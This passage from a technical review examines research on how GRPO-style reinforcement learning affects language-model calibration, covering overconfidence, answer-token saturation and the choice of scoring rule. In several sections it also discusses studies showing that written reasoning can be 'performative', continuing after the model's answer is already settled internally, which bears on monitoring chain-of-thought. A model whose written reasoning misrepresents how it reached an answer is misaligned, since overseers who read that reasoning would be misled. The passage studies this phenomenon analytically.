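| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

For token-based confidence, the positive calibration error of 0.362 and the ECE of 0.248 can't both be right. In Ma and colleagues' formula, positive calibration error is the sum of some of the terms in the ECE, so it can't be larger than the ECE. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers, which would make it the average gap within those bins. For stated confidence, both errors fell.

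The average gap between confidence and accuracy seems to have narrowed as well. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while token-based confidence rose about 10 points. Ma and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons. These results show that GRPO made Qwen3-8B more confident, but they are much weaker evidence that its confidence moved further from its accuracy.

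The AUROC is better evidence of harm, because a gain in accuracy doesn't automatically change it. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five sets, to an average barely above chance. The GRPO training prompts didn't ask for a confidence, so this drop was a side effect of training on answers alone.

The meaning of the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is also unclear. Ma and colleagues multiply token probabilities. If the product for a complete worked solution averaged 0.88, two attempts at the same problem would usually match word for word, which is implausible for a model like this. The figure probably covers only the final answer or averages over tokens in some way. If it averages over the whole response, it measures how predictable the model's wording is, which can change while the final answer stays the same.

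### Whether the best policy always writes the same solution

Ma and colleagues argue that this kind of training inherently produces overconfidence. They claim that, unless the objective also rewards variety, any model that maximises expected accuracy must put all its probability on one correct rollout (a complete generated response).

As stated, this claim is too strong. Suppose a problem has three correct solutions, A, B and C. A policy that always writes A has an expected reward of 1, but so does one that writes each solution a third of the time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct rollouts reaches the same maximum. Their proof then considers only the extreme points of the set of possible policies, where one rollout has all the probability. This kind of optimization problem always has an optimum at an extreme point, but it can also have optima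 elsewhere.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that produces only correct outputs is optimal under this reward. If a model settles on one solution, the cause must be the way training proceeds, and they describe how this can happen.

Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method with probability 0.4 and by another with probability 0.1, and writes 16 rollouts. On average, 6.4 rollouts use the common method and 1.6 use the rare one. All correct rollouts have the same advantage, so the common method receives four times as much reinforcement. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

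η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the effective step size, A is the advantage of a correct rollout, K is the number of rollouts, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the common and the rare method. The change is positive as long as π₁ is larger, and for a given advantage it grows as the gap widens. A method with a probability of only 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at all among 16 rollouts. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the methods that do.

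Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated probability on the output that was most likely at the start. When all three began with equal probability, chance differences in the first samples determined which one became dominant.

They also modified GRPO to give rarer correct rollouts more weight and tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy was 2.0 points lower for the smallest model and almost unchanged for the other two. Since both methods reward the same answers, the result supports the view that the loss of variety comes from the training process and is at least partly avoidable. They didn't measure calibration.

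### From fewer solutions to overconfidence

Losing variety is different from becoming overconfident. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes successful learning, which moves probability from wrong rollouts to right ones, from collapse, which concentrates it on fewer kinds of correct solution. The paper measures collapse by the effective number of solutions, which is the exponential of their entropy. Four equally likely solutions count as 4, while four with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6.

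Neither change makes the model overconfident on the question where it occurs. If a model always gets the right number, using any of ten derivations, and training leaves it with only one, the words in that derivation become more probable, but the final answer is still right every time.

To be overconfident, a model must concentrate on a wrong answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites several recent studies in which models settled on a narrow range of answers after RLVR. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a correctness reward gives every wrong rollout the same zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree. The process described by Lochab and colleagues doesn't extend to common wrong answers, however, because wrong rollouts have a negative advantage. When A is negative, the formula lowers the probability of the more common of two wrong answers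 relative to the rarer one. A group of rollouts that are all wrong has no effect on the model. So in this simplified model, where training adjusts the probability of each output separately, practising a question doesn't by itself entrench a wrong answer to it.

Real models use the same parameters for every question, so training on one question affects others. Ma and colleagues build on this to argue that a model that has become nearly certain of its output on a training question will probably be nearly certain on similar questions too, because its probabilities change smoothly with the input. But changing one number in a problem can change the whole solution, so the right answer needn't change smoothly. The model may then give the old answer, or follow the old method, just as confidently as before.

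This account of how confidence gained on solved problems could spread to unsolved ones is plausible, but Ma and colleagues offer it only as a theoretical argument. A direct test would measure confidence before and after RLVR, both on training problems and on slightly altered versions with different answers. Althoubi found that wrong answers agree with each other more often when a model reasons, which is consistent with the account. But he switched reasoning on and off in already trained models, so his results don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

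### Training models to predict chance outcomes

The clearest case of a training algorithm causing overconfidence comes from a different task. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of events whose outcomes even a perfect forecaster couldn't know. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that predicted 0.9 received ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the event happened and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it didn't. Like the Brier score, this reward is a proper scoring rule.

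For their first experiment, they simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories. They drew each category's probability of a "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1, then used that probability to randomly generate the outcome of each question in the category. The "language model" was a table of probabilities that output one of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

The experiment compared ordinary GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division by the standard deviation; PPO, an older algorithm that subtracts a learned prediction of the reward; and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. All three alternatives learned well-calibrated probabilities. Ordinary GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239, about what such extreme predictions should produce,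 because true probabilities between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below the predicted 0.99.

For the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used data from a large biological study in which researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. Qwen3-4B received the name of a targeted gene and a list of 15 genes that mark a particular pattern of activity. It had to estimate the chance, from 1 to 99 percent, that reducing the targeted gene's activity would strongly affect that pattern. The data contained equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects, and the test used genes that the model hadn't seen in training.

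| Training algorithm | Simulated: ECE | Simulated: AUROC | Gene experiment: ECE | Gene experiment: AUROC | Gene experiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy, which counts a prediction above 50% as a "yes", hardly differed between the algorithms, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

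The 0.292 comes from a late version of the GRPO model, not the best one training produced. For the other models, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version that scored best on validation data, but they took the GRPO model from the same late step, even though its validation score had begun to drop early in training. A developer who stopped training when the score began to drop would have had a less overconfident model.

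### How the division reverses an advantage

All the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so the algorithm scores them against the same outcome, and the standard deviation of their rewards depends on that outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model predicts 0.7 in half of its rollouts and 0.9 in the other half. The honest prediction of 0.7 should win. With the log-likelihood reward, the figures are:

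| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Reward for predicting 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Mean reward of the group | −0.23 | −1.75 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.126 | 0.549 |
| Reward for 0.9, minus the mean | +0.126 | −0.549 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |

The true advantage of predicting 0.9 is the average of its gain and its loss, weighted by how often each occurs:

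0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 ≈ −0.08

It is negative, so training should make 0.9 less common. After the division, the average is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

and training makes 0.9 more common. (This example is a calculation from the approximate formula below, not a result that Bereket and Leskovec report.)

The loss from predicting 0.9 when the event doesn't happen is more than four times the gain when it does, which is why the honest prediction is best. Dividing the loss and the gain each by its own standard deviation makes them equal, so only which prediction did better, and how often, still matters. The higher prediction does better whenever the event happens, which is more than half the time. The same is true of 0.99 against 0.9, so the model keeps moving towards the extreme. If the true probability were below one half, the lower prediction would be favoured for the same reason. The simulated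 experiment shows this pattern.

The general formula for the true advantage of a prediction q, when the event has probability p, is

A(q) = p × (r₁(q) − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (r₀(q) − μ₀)

Here r₁(q) is the reward for predicting q if the event happens, r₀(q) is the reward if it doesn't, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's average rewards in the two cases. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO without the division estimates this advantage correctly, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts. With the division, the expected estimate is approximately

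p × (r₁(q) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) × (r₀(q) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the average standard deviations in the two cases and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The approximation assumes large groups and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. The gene experiment used only four rollouts per question, so the formula describes it loosely, although the overconfidence it predicts did appear.

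The bias depends on what the model currently predicts. In simulations with a true probability of 0.7, GRPO's estimates were close to the true advantages when the model's predictions were spread evenly over the scale. When the predictions clustered around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher predictions, and the overestimate grew as the model became more extreme. As predictions rise above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so dividing by them shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward.

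Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. With a reward based on the Brier score, the true advantage of 0.9 in the example is −0.02, and after the division it is again +0.4. Bereket and Leskovec note that an existing variant, Dr. GRPO, already omits the division for a different reason, that it biases how much weight training gives to questions of different difficulty.

### When the distortion isn't overconfidence

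Many forecasting questions have more than two possible outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to this case in October 2026. They showed that with the division, training in effect aims at a different set of probabilities from the true ones. Apart from ε, the target for each outcome is

true probability ÷ standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs

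rescaled so that the targets add up to 1. The target equals the truth only when all the standard deviations are the same.

In the two-outcome example, this target is 0.91 instead of 0.7. If the model then moves up and splits its predictions between 0.9 and 0.99, the target rises to 0.98, so the model never catches up with it until it reaches the end of the scale. With three outcomes, other distortions are possible, as these made-up standard deviations show:

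| Standard deviations for A, B and C | Target for A (true 0.50) | Target for B (true 0.30) | Target for C (true 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The forecast becomes sharper when more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as in the second row. In the third row it becomes flatter, and in the last row the outcome that was least likely gets the highest probability. Ye and colleagues derive the target for very large groups of rollouts that all rely on the same evidence. The target describes the direction of a single update and doesn't establish where training will end.

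They tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters that searched a dated news archive before forecasting real events. They trained it with and without the division, under both a Brier reward and a logarithmic one, and changed nothing else. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
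|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Under the Brier reward, the model trained with the division also produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, each of which received the worst possible score, compared with 3 for the model trained without it. Under the logarithmic reward, the numbers were similar (10 and 13), so unusable forecasts can't explain the difference in scores there. Ye and colleagues then compared only the questions on which both models gave usable forecasts and still found significantly better scores without the division. The models didn't differ significantly in how often their favoured outcome came true.

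In both pairs, the distortion was excessive sharpness. So although the theory allows for other errors, the simulated data, the gene experiment and this much larger model all showed overconfidence.

### How much of this applies to mathematics

The mechanism that Bereket and Leskovec found requires a reward for the stated probability and an outcome that varies when the question stays the same. Ordinary training on mathematics has neither, though Ma and colleagues cite the work as evidence that RLVR often harms calibration.

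A mathematics problem has one fixed correct answer, so correct rollouts always score above the mean of a group that contains both correct and incorrect ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't change that. The reversal in the forecasting example arose only from averaging over two possible outcomes with different standard deviations.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make this precise. With 0-or-1 rewards, large groups and a negligible ε, GRPO maximises the average over questions of

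2 × arcsin(√p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer. Without the division, it would maximise the average of p itself. Both increase steadily with p, so for any single question the best policy is the same: always answer correctly. The division does change how much each question counts. A small gain in p counts about five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%. If the model can't master every question, this may affect which ones it improves on.

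The division might still contribute to overconfidence indirectly. Because of it, training keeps increasing the model's certainty on questions it already gets right 99% of the time, and that extra certainty could spread to harder questions. Davis and Recht don't examine calibration, and Bereket and Leskovec's comparison is inconclusive here because their models weren't solving problems with fixed answers. One could test this by training two models on mathematics, one with the division and one without, and comparing their confidence at equal accuracy.

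For mathematics, the better-supported explanations are that the reward doesn't penalise confident errors and that training sharpens the model's output generally. Some of the overconfidence may also predate RLVR, since some base models already have it.

The chance-outcome result can also apply to mathematics when developers add a reward for accurate confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every rollout on a question, so that all the rollouts in a group are right or wrong together, and such answers are right for 70% of questions. If the model can't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, its correctness is effectively random given the information it has. Dividing by the standard deviation would then favour a stated confidence of 0.9 over 0.7, as in the forecasting example. If every group instead contained the same proportion of right and wrong rollouts,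 the groups would have the same standard deviation and the distortion would largely disappear. The risk should therefore be greatest for models that repeat the same answer on every run.

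## What the probability of the final answer measures, and when that answer is settled

Several of the experiments on RLVR and overconfidence measure the model's confidence by the answer probability, which takes very little compute and seems to show directly how sure the model is. But a reasoning-trained model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, and by then hardly any other answer would fit the text. Experiments on small Qwen models suggest that this probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. If so, the model's real uncertainty must show up before it settles on that answer.

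### Supervised training and GRPO on the same questions

Yaldiz and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In supervised training, the model saw a question with its correct option and learned to give that option a higher probability. In GRPO, the model reasoned for up to 256 tokens before choosing. Both methods used the same 500 questions from CommonsenseQA. A second experiment used 500 messages from a content-moderation dataset published by OpenAI, and the model had to label each message "Safe" or "Unsafe".

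The CommonsenseQA results for the smallest and largest models were as follows. The last column is the sum of the accuracy and the ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 67.5% | 29.91 | 97.4% |
| 1.7B, supervised | 68.6% | 7.36 | 75.9% |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.7% | 24.39 | 98.1% |
| 8B, before training | 80.5% | 16.78 | 97.3% |
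| 8B, supervised | 81.3% | 5.96 | 87.3% |
| 8B, GRPO | 83.8% | 14.80 | 98.6% |

The confidences clustered near 1 both before training and after GRPO, so the true averages in those rows must be close to the figures in the last column. GRPO therefore raised average confidence by only about a point. The overconfidence existed before training, and GRPO did not remove it.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the stronger claim that GRPO and similar methods induce overconfidence by exploiting the reward. The Qwen3 results don't rule this out, because the starting models were finished chat models that could already reason. Their overconfidence may have come from earlier training with such methods.

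The low ECE after supervised training is also hard to interpret because the models differed in more than training method. The supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. A supervised model that reasoned before answering might have been just as overconfident as the GRPO models.

There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason to expect the two methods to differ. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and option A is right for 70% of them and option B for 30%. If the model chooses A with probability q, its expected reward under RLVR is

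0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q = 1. Supervised training minimises the average of −ln(probability of the right option), which is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q = 0.7. So supervised training rewards a calibrated answer probability, and RLVR rewards always picking the likelier option. Yaldiz and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix, where they argue that RLVR would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident. They didn't have a well-calibrated reasoning model on which to test this.

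### Swapping the reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues next checked whether the models ever produced less certain answers that training could have reinforced. Before training, they sampled 64 rollouts per question from each model and recorded the probability of the chosen option. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of these probabilities were above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

They correctly conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because there are no calibrated rollouts to reinforce. But ordinary RLVR wouldn't favour such rollouts even if they existed, so the result matters more for anyone who hopes to fix the answer probability by rewarding the rollouts in which it is best calibrated.

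To find out why the probabilities were so high, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer. For example, if the model had chosen option B on a question about where people keep milk, they would replace its reasoning with what it had written for another question, perhaps one about birds, where it had chosen option D. They then had the model choose an option for the milk question.

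| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: rollouts with answer probability above 0.99 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Moderation: rollouts with answer probability above 0.99 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| CommonsenseQA: decisions that flipped after the swap | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Moderation: decisions that flipped after the swap | 100% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

The models nearly always switched to the answer that the inserted reasoning supported, again with a probability close to 1. If producing the answer token involved an independent check of the question, such an obvious mismatch should have lowered the token's probability. Yaldiz and colleagues call writing the answer an extraction step, in which the model copies the conclusion of the preceding text. On this account, a probability of 0.99 means that the text clearly implies the answer, and it could be just as high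 for a bad argument as for a good one.

The experiment tested only small models from one family, with short reasoning and answers of a single letter or word. The inserted reasoning came from a different question, so the swap may mostly show that a model told "the answer is D" will write D. A harder test would insert a plausible but mistaken argument about the same question. The researchers assume that the swap made the models less certain internally, but they didn't measure this.

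### Where the uncertainty goes

A model can be quite unsure of an answer and still give it a probability near 1 in every rollout. Suppose 60% of its chains of thought argue for B and 40% for C, and each chain ends by giving its own conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other option 0.01. The overall probability of B is an average over the chains:

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

The answer probability in a single rollout is 0.99, but this doesn't capture the uncertainty about which argument the model will write. Only repeated sampling reveals that uncertainty. This would explain why, in *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning usually made the answer probability worse calibrated but improved the calibration of agreement across samples.

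In a small experiment in the same paper, a model reasoned and answered, then did so again several times in the same conversation. The first answer had a probability noticeably below 1. After that answer was in the conversation, the probability rose to almost exactly 1, although the model didn't become more accurate. According to the paper, reasoning that converges on a conclusion has the same effect, even if it doesn't state the answer word for word.

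*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* was meant to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, using the correct answers as the standard. The researchers found that when a model names an option while reasoning, it biases the probability of that option in the final answer, which made the planned comparison unsound.

Measuring the probability earlier, where the reasoning first mentions the answer, may not help. *TERMINATOR* (2026) lined up many chains of thought at that point and averaged token confidence across them. Confidence consistently spiked there, which suggests that the preceding text had already largely determined the answer.

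Writing out the working seems to be enough to push the answer's probability close to 1, with or without reasoning training. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on arithmetic word problems. On GSMHard, a set with large numbers, the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B got 35.0% right, and a Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 32.0% right. If both models were overconfident throughout, their answer tokens had average probabilities of about 97% and 96% respectively. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the ECE equalled the error rate on all three sets of problems, so practically all its answer probabilities were 1.

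A saturated probability can still rank answers usefully, as it did in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment. This may be because clear arguments are right more often than muddled ones.

### Training the answer token directly

Yaldiz and colleagues therefore propose training only the reasoning with GRPO and training the answer token with a separate loss. This loss pushes the answer's probability towards 1 when the answer is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it is wrong. They chose equality because pushing a wrong option any lower would make a different option more probable, and the model's answer would then contradict its reasoning.

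This lowered the ECE in all twelve combinations of model and question set. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.7B model's ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy. The 4B model's ECE fell from 17.0 to 12.9, but its accuracy also fell, from 81.8% to 79.2%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that the models hadn't trained on, the 8B model's ECE fell from 4.9 to 1.8. Supervised training without reasoning still gave a lower ECE in nine of the twelve cases.

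The loss has some overconfidence built into it. Suppose a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, a share p of them are right, and there are K options. The best it can do under this loss is to give its chosen option a probability of

p + (1 − p)/K

With p = 0.6, the result is 0.68 for five options and 0.80 for two. The excess is largest for yes-or-no decisions, the kind the researchers recommend the method for. In the moderation experiment, this excess would account for about 5.7 of the 8.7 points of ECE that remained for the 1.7B model.

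The result also suggests that the answer token can do more than extract a conclusion. After this training, its probabilities were more spread out and followed accuracy more closely, so training can apparently make them reflect signs of problems in the reasoning. It is unclear how well they distinguish individual wrong answers from correct ones, because Yaldiz and colleagues report several kinds of calibration error but not AUROC.

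### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

If the text already determines the answer by the time the model writes it, the model must have settled on it earlier. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this point in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used three methods at many points in each chain of thought:

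1. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
3. A second language model read the text so far and reported whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe assigned at least 90% confidence to the final answer at every step. In one of these responses, to a question about a historical term, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

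On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. The models apparently worked out these answers as they wrote. Backtracking and second thoughts were about half as common per step in the MMLU responses where the probe was confident throughout. So a model that writes "wait" is more likely to be unsure, even though the timing of such remarks didn't reliably match changes in the probe.

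The probes were well calibrated, but they don't solve the problem of the saturated answer token, because they were trained to predict the model's own answer and a model can settle early on a wrong one. High probe confidence means that further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, so it can be used to save computation. On MMLU, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

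In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems. At each step, they converted the model's internal state directly into token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this probability exceeded 0.3, then compared its commitment with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps.

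Five detectors for different kinds of mismatch fired 168,302 times in total. In 58.0% of these cases, the internal reading had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. This figure covers only mismatches, so it doesn't mean that 58% of all reasoning comes after the answer is settled. The detectors also overlap, since most of the flagged steps in a large sample met more than one definition.

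To test whether such steps matter, the researchers replaced one flagged step with text of the same length from a flagged step in another problem, left the rest of the reasoning intact, and had the model answer. Over 1,733 cases, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The flagged steps therefore mattered less than others, though a typical single step didn't matter much either.

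The average also hides opposite effects on different tasks. Replacing a flagged step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects but lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems. The model was evidently still using some of the steps the detector marked as redundant.

A second test cut the reasoning off at a flagged step and made the model answer there. Where several steps qualified, Li, Yang and colleagues chose the one where the internal probability of the correct answer was highest, which favoured flagged steps over random ones. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and they take this as their cleanest evidence that the flagged steps add nothing. Compared with a cut one or two steps away from the flagged step, the advantage was 2.8 points, and there was none on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond.

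The method's main drawback for studying confident errors is that it tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own, so it can detect a model settling early on the right answer but not on a wrong one. The pattern also isn't unique to reasoning training. At 32 billion parameters, it made up 57.6% of detections in the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and 37.4% in the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At 7 billion, its share was slightly higher in the reasoning model.

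### How much the first step decides

A model that settles early on a wrong answer still has thousands of tokens left in which to correct itself. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, investigated how often models do this. They sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 AIME problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They then made the model answer from the first step alone.

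When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average than when it was right. The correlation between the two was 0.60. Some of this probably reflects difficulty, because a model is more likely to get both answers right on an easy problem. The researchers dropped problems that the model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three levels of difficulty, and the gap remained at every level. But each level spans a third of the accuracy scale, so problems within a level can still differ in difficulty.

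In their next experiment, they took the model's concluding summary from a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and presented the rest as the model's first step. In a second version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Final accuracy after the correct opening | Final accuracy after the altered opening |
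|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Unlike the models in the reasoning swap, these models could reason freely after the altered text, but they still failed to recover in most cases. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only about 1,100 more tokens on average, so it can't have reworked many of the problems from the beginning. However, the inserted text was a nearly complete solution with a wrong number in it. A real first step is usually more tentative, and a model may be right to give more weight to a finished solution.

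Real first steps did much less damage. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark, LaBoR, from 53 competition problems, each with a faulty opening written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept only openings that had led both that model and its 14-billion-parameter version to fail to reach the right answer. These openings lowered the accuracy of most models tested by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, got 47.2% right and was unaffected.

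An early error seems to carry through to the final answer in small models, but the 40% figure overstates the harm caused by the first step itself. The result for Qwen3-235B suggests larger models may recover better, although one model on 53 problems isn't much evidence. The researchers couldn't run the same test on closed models, whose APIs don't let users insert text into the model's own reasoning.

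### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Because the last token has so little uncertainty left, several researchers have examined the tokens before it. Ma, Schell and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, which gave a lower ECE than using answer tokens alone for every model and set of problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages for right and wrong responses started out the same and diverged as the model wrote.

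The low ECE is partly a coincidence, though. Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.006 on easy problems, where its accuracy was 95.8%, and 0.144 on GSMHard, where its accuracy was 81.0%. An average token probability of about 0.95 on both sets would fit these figures. Tokens in fluent text typically have about that probability, which happened to match the model's accuracy on the easy problems. Average token probability is better suited to ranking responses than to estimating the chance that a response is correct.

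Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, studied how training affects how well a model's probabilities rank responses at three stages. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained the first to imitate correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, the second with GRPO, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target for every token.

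Their measure of confidence at each position is

c = −(1/k) × (sum of ln p over the k most probable next tokens)

with k = 20. It rises as the model concentrates on one token, because the others then have very small probabilities. With only two candidates, for example, an even split gives 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31. These values aren't probabilities, so although the paper speaks of calibration, what it actually tests is discrimination.

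Confidence before reasoning is the value of c at the first token, and the researchers tested whether it predicts which problems a majority vote will get right. Confidence after reasoning is the average of c over the response. The researchers sampled 256 responses per problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident ones. The results below are averages over four sets of problems.

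| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among the most confident 10% | Position-aware vote, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% | not tested |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% | 54.7% |

The GRPO model had the worst signal before reasoning and the best one afterwards. Its early confidence had an average AUROC of 0.320, well below chance, and was below 0.5 on all four sets, so the model tended to be more certain of its first token on problems it would fail. Li, Du and colleagues describe this early confidence as uninformative, but reversing the ranking would give an average AUROC of 0.680, better than any other model in the table. It isn't clear why the model was more confident on problems it would fail.

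The GRPO model's right and wrong responses to AIME problems had nearly the same confidence at first, but their confidence diverged quickly after the model had made what the researchers call a commitment to a reasoning path. The researchers attribute the early similarity to GRPO rewarding only the outcome, which doesn't push the model's early confidence up or down, whereas imitation trains every token. The later divergence probably occurs because attempts start in much the same way, by restating the problem and setting up notation, before the model chooses a method. A sound method would then lead to predictable steps, while a mistaken one would lead to awkward expressions and dead ends where the next token is harder to predict. The researchers inferred the moment of commitment from the confidence curves, so they haven't shown independently that commitment causes the change.

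The distilled model showed the reverse pattern. Its confidence was useful early in the reasoning, but later became higher on wrong responses than on right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole response mixes the two parts, which helps explain why voting among its most confident responses lowered accuracy by 5 points.

The position-aware method, PosConf, uses confidence only from the part of each response where it is informative, which is the last 40% for the GRPO model. A vote among the 5% of responses with the highest confidence in that part was right 63.5% of the time, 6.1 points more than a vote among all responses. Most of this gain comes from filtering by confidence rather than from using position, since averaging confidence over the whole response already reached 62.8% with the top 10%. At equal cut-offs, using position added 3.4 points for the top 5% and 0.5 points for the top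 10%.

The gain was also uneven. It was 14.7 points on the 2025 AIME, or between four and five of the 30 problems, but averaged 3.3 points on the other three sets. The researchers chose the intervals using the 2024 AIME, one of the four test sets, though the largest gain came on a set they hadn't used to choose them. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, tested only on mathematics problems.

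Length may also account for part of the gain. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined DeepConf, the source of Li, Du and colleagues' confidence measure, and found a length effect that can be mistaken for a signal about correctness. If wrong attempts tend to be longer, a filter that happens to favour short responses will improve the vote even if confidence carries no information. The comparison with a plain majority vote can't show whether the gain comes from confidence or length, but a comparison with a vote among the shortest 5% of responses would.

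## Correct steps followed by a wrong final answer

Models sometimes write correct steps and then give a wrong final answer. This is a reasoning-answer mismatch, in which the final answer differs from the conclusion of the written reasoning, and it is a problem for anyone who checks a model's work by reading its steps. In the reasoning swap, however, small models nearly always gave the answer that the preceding text supported.

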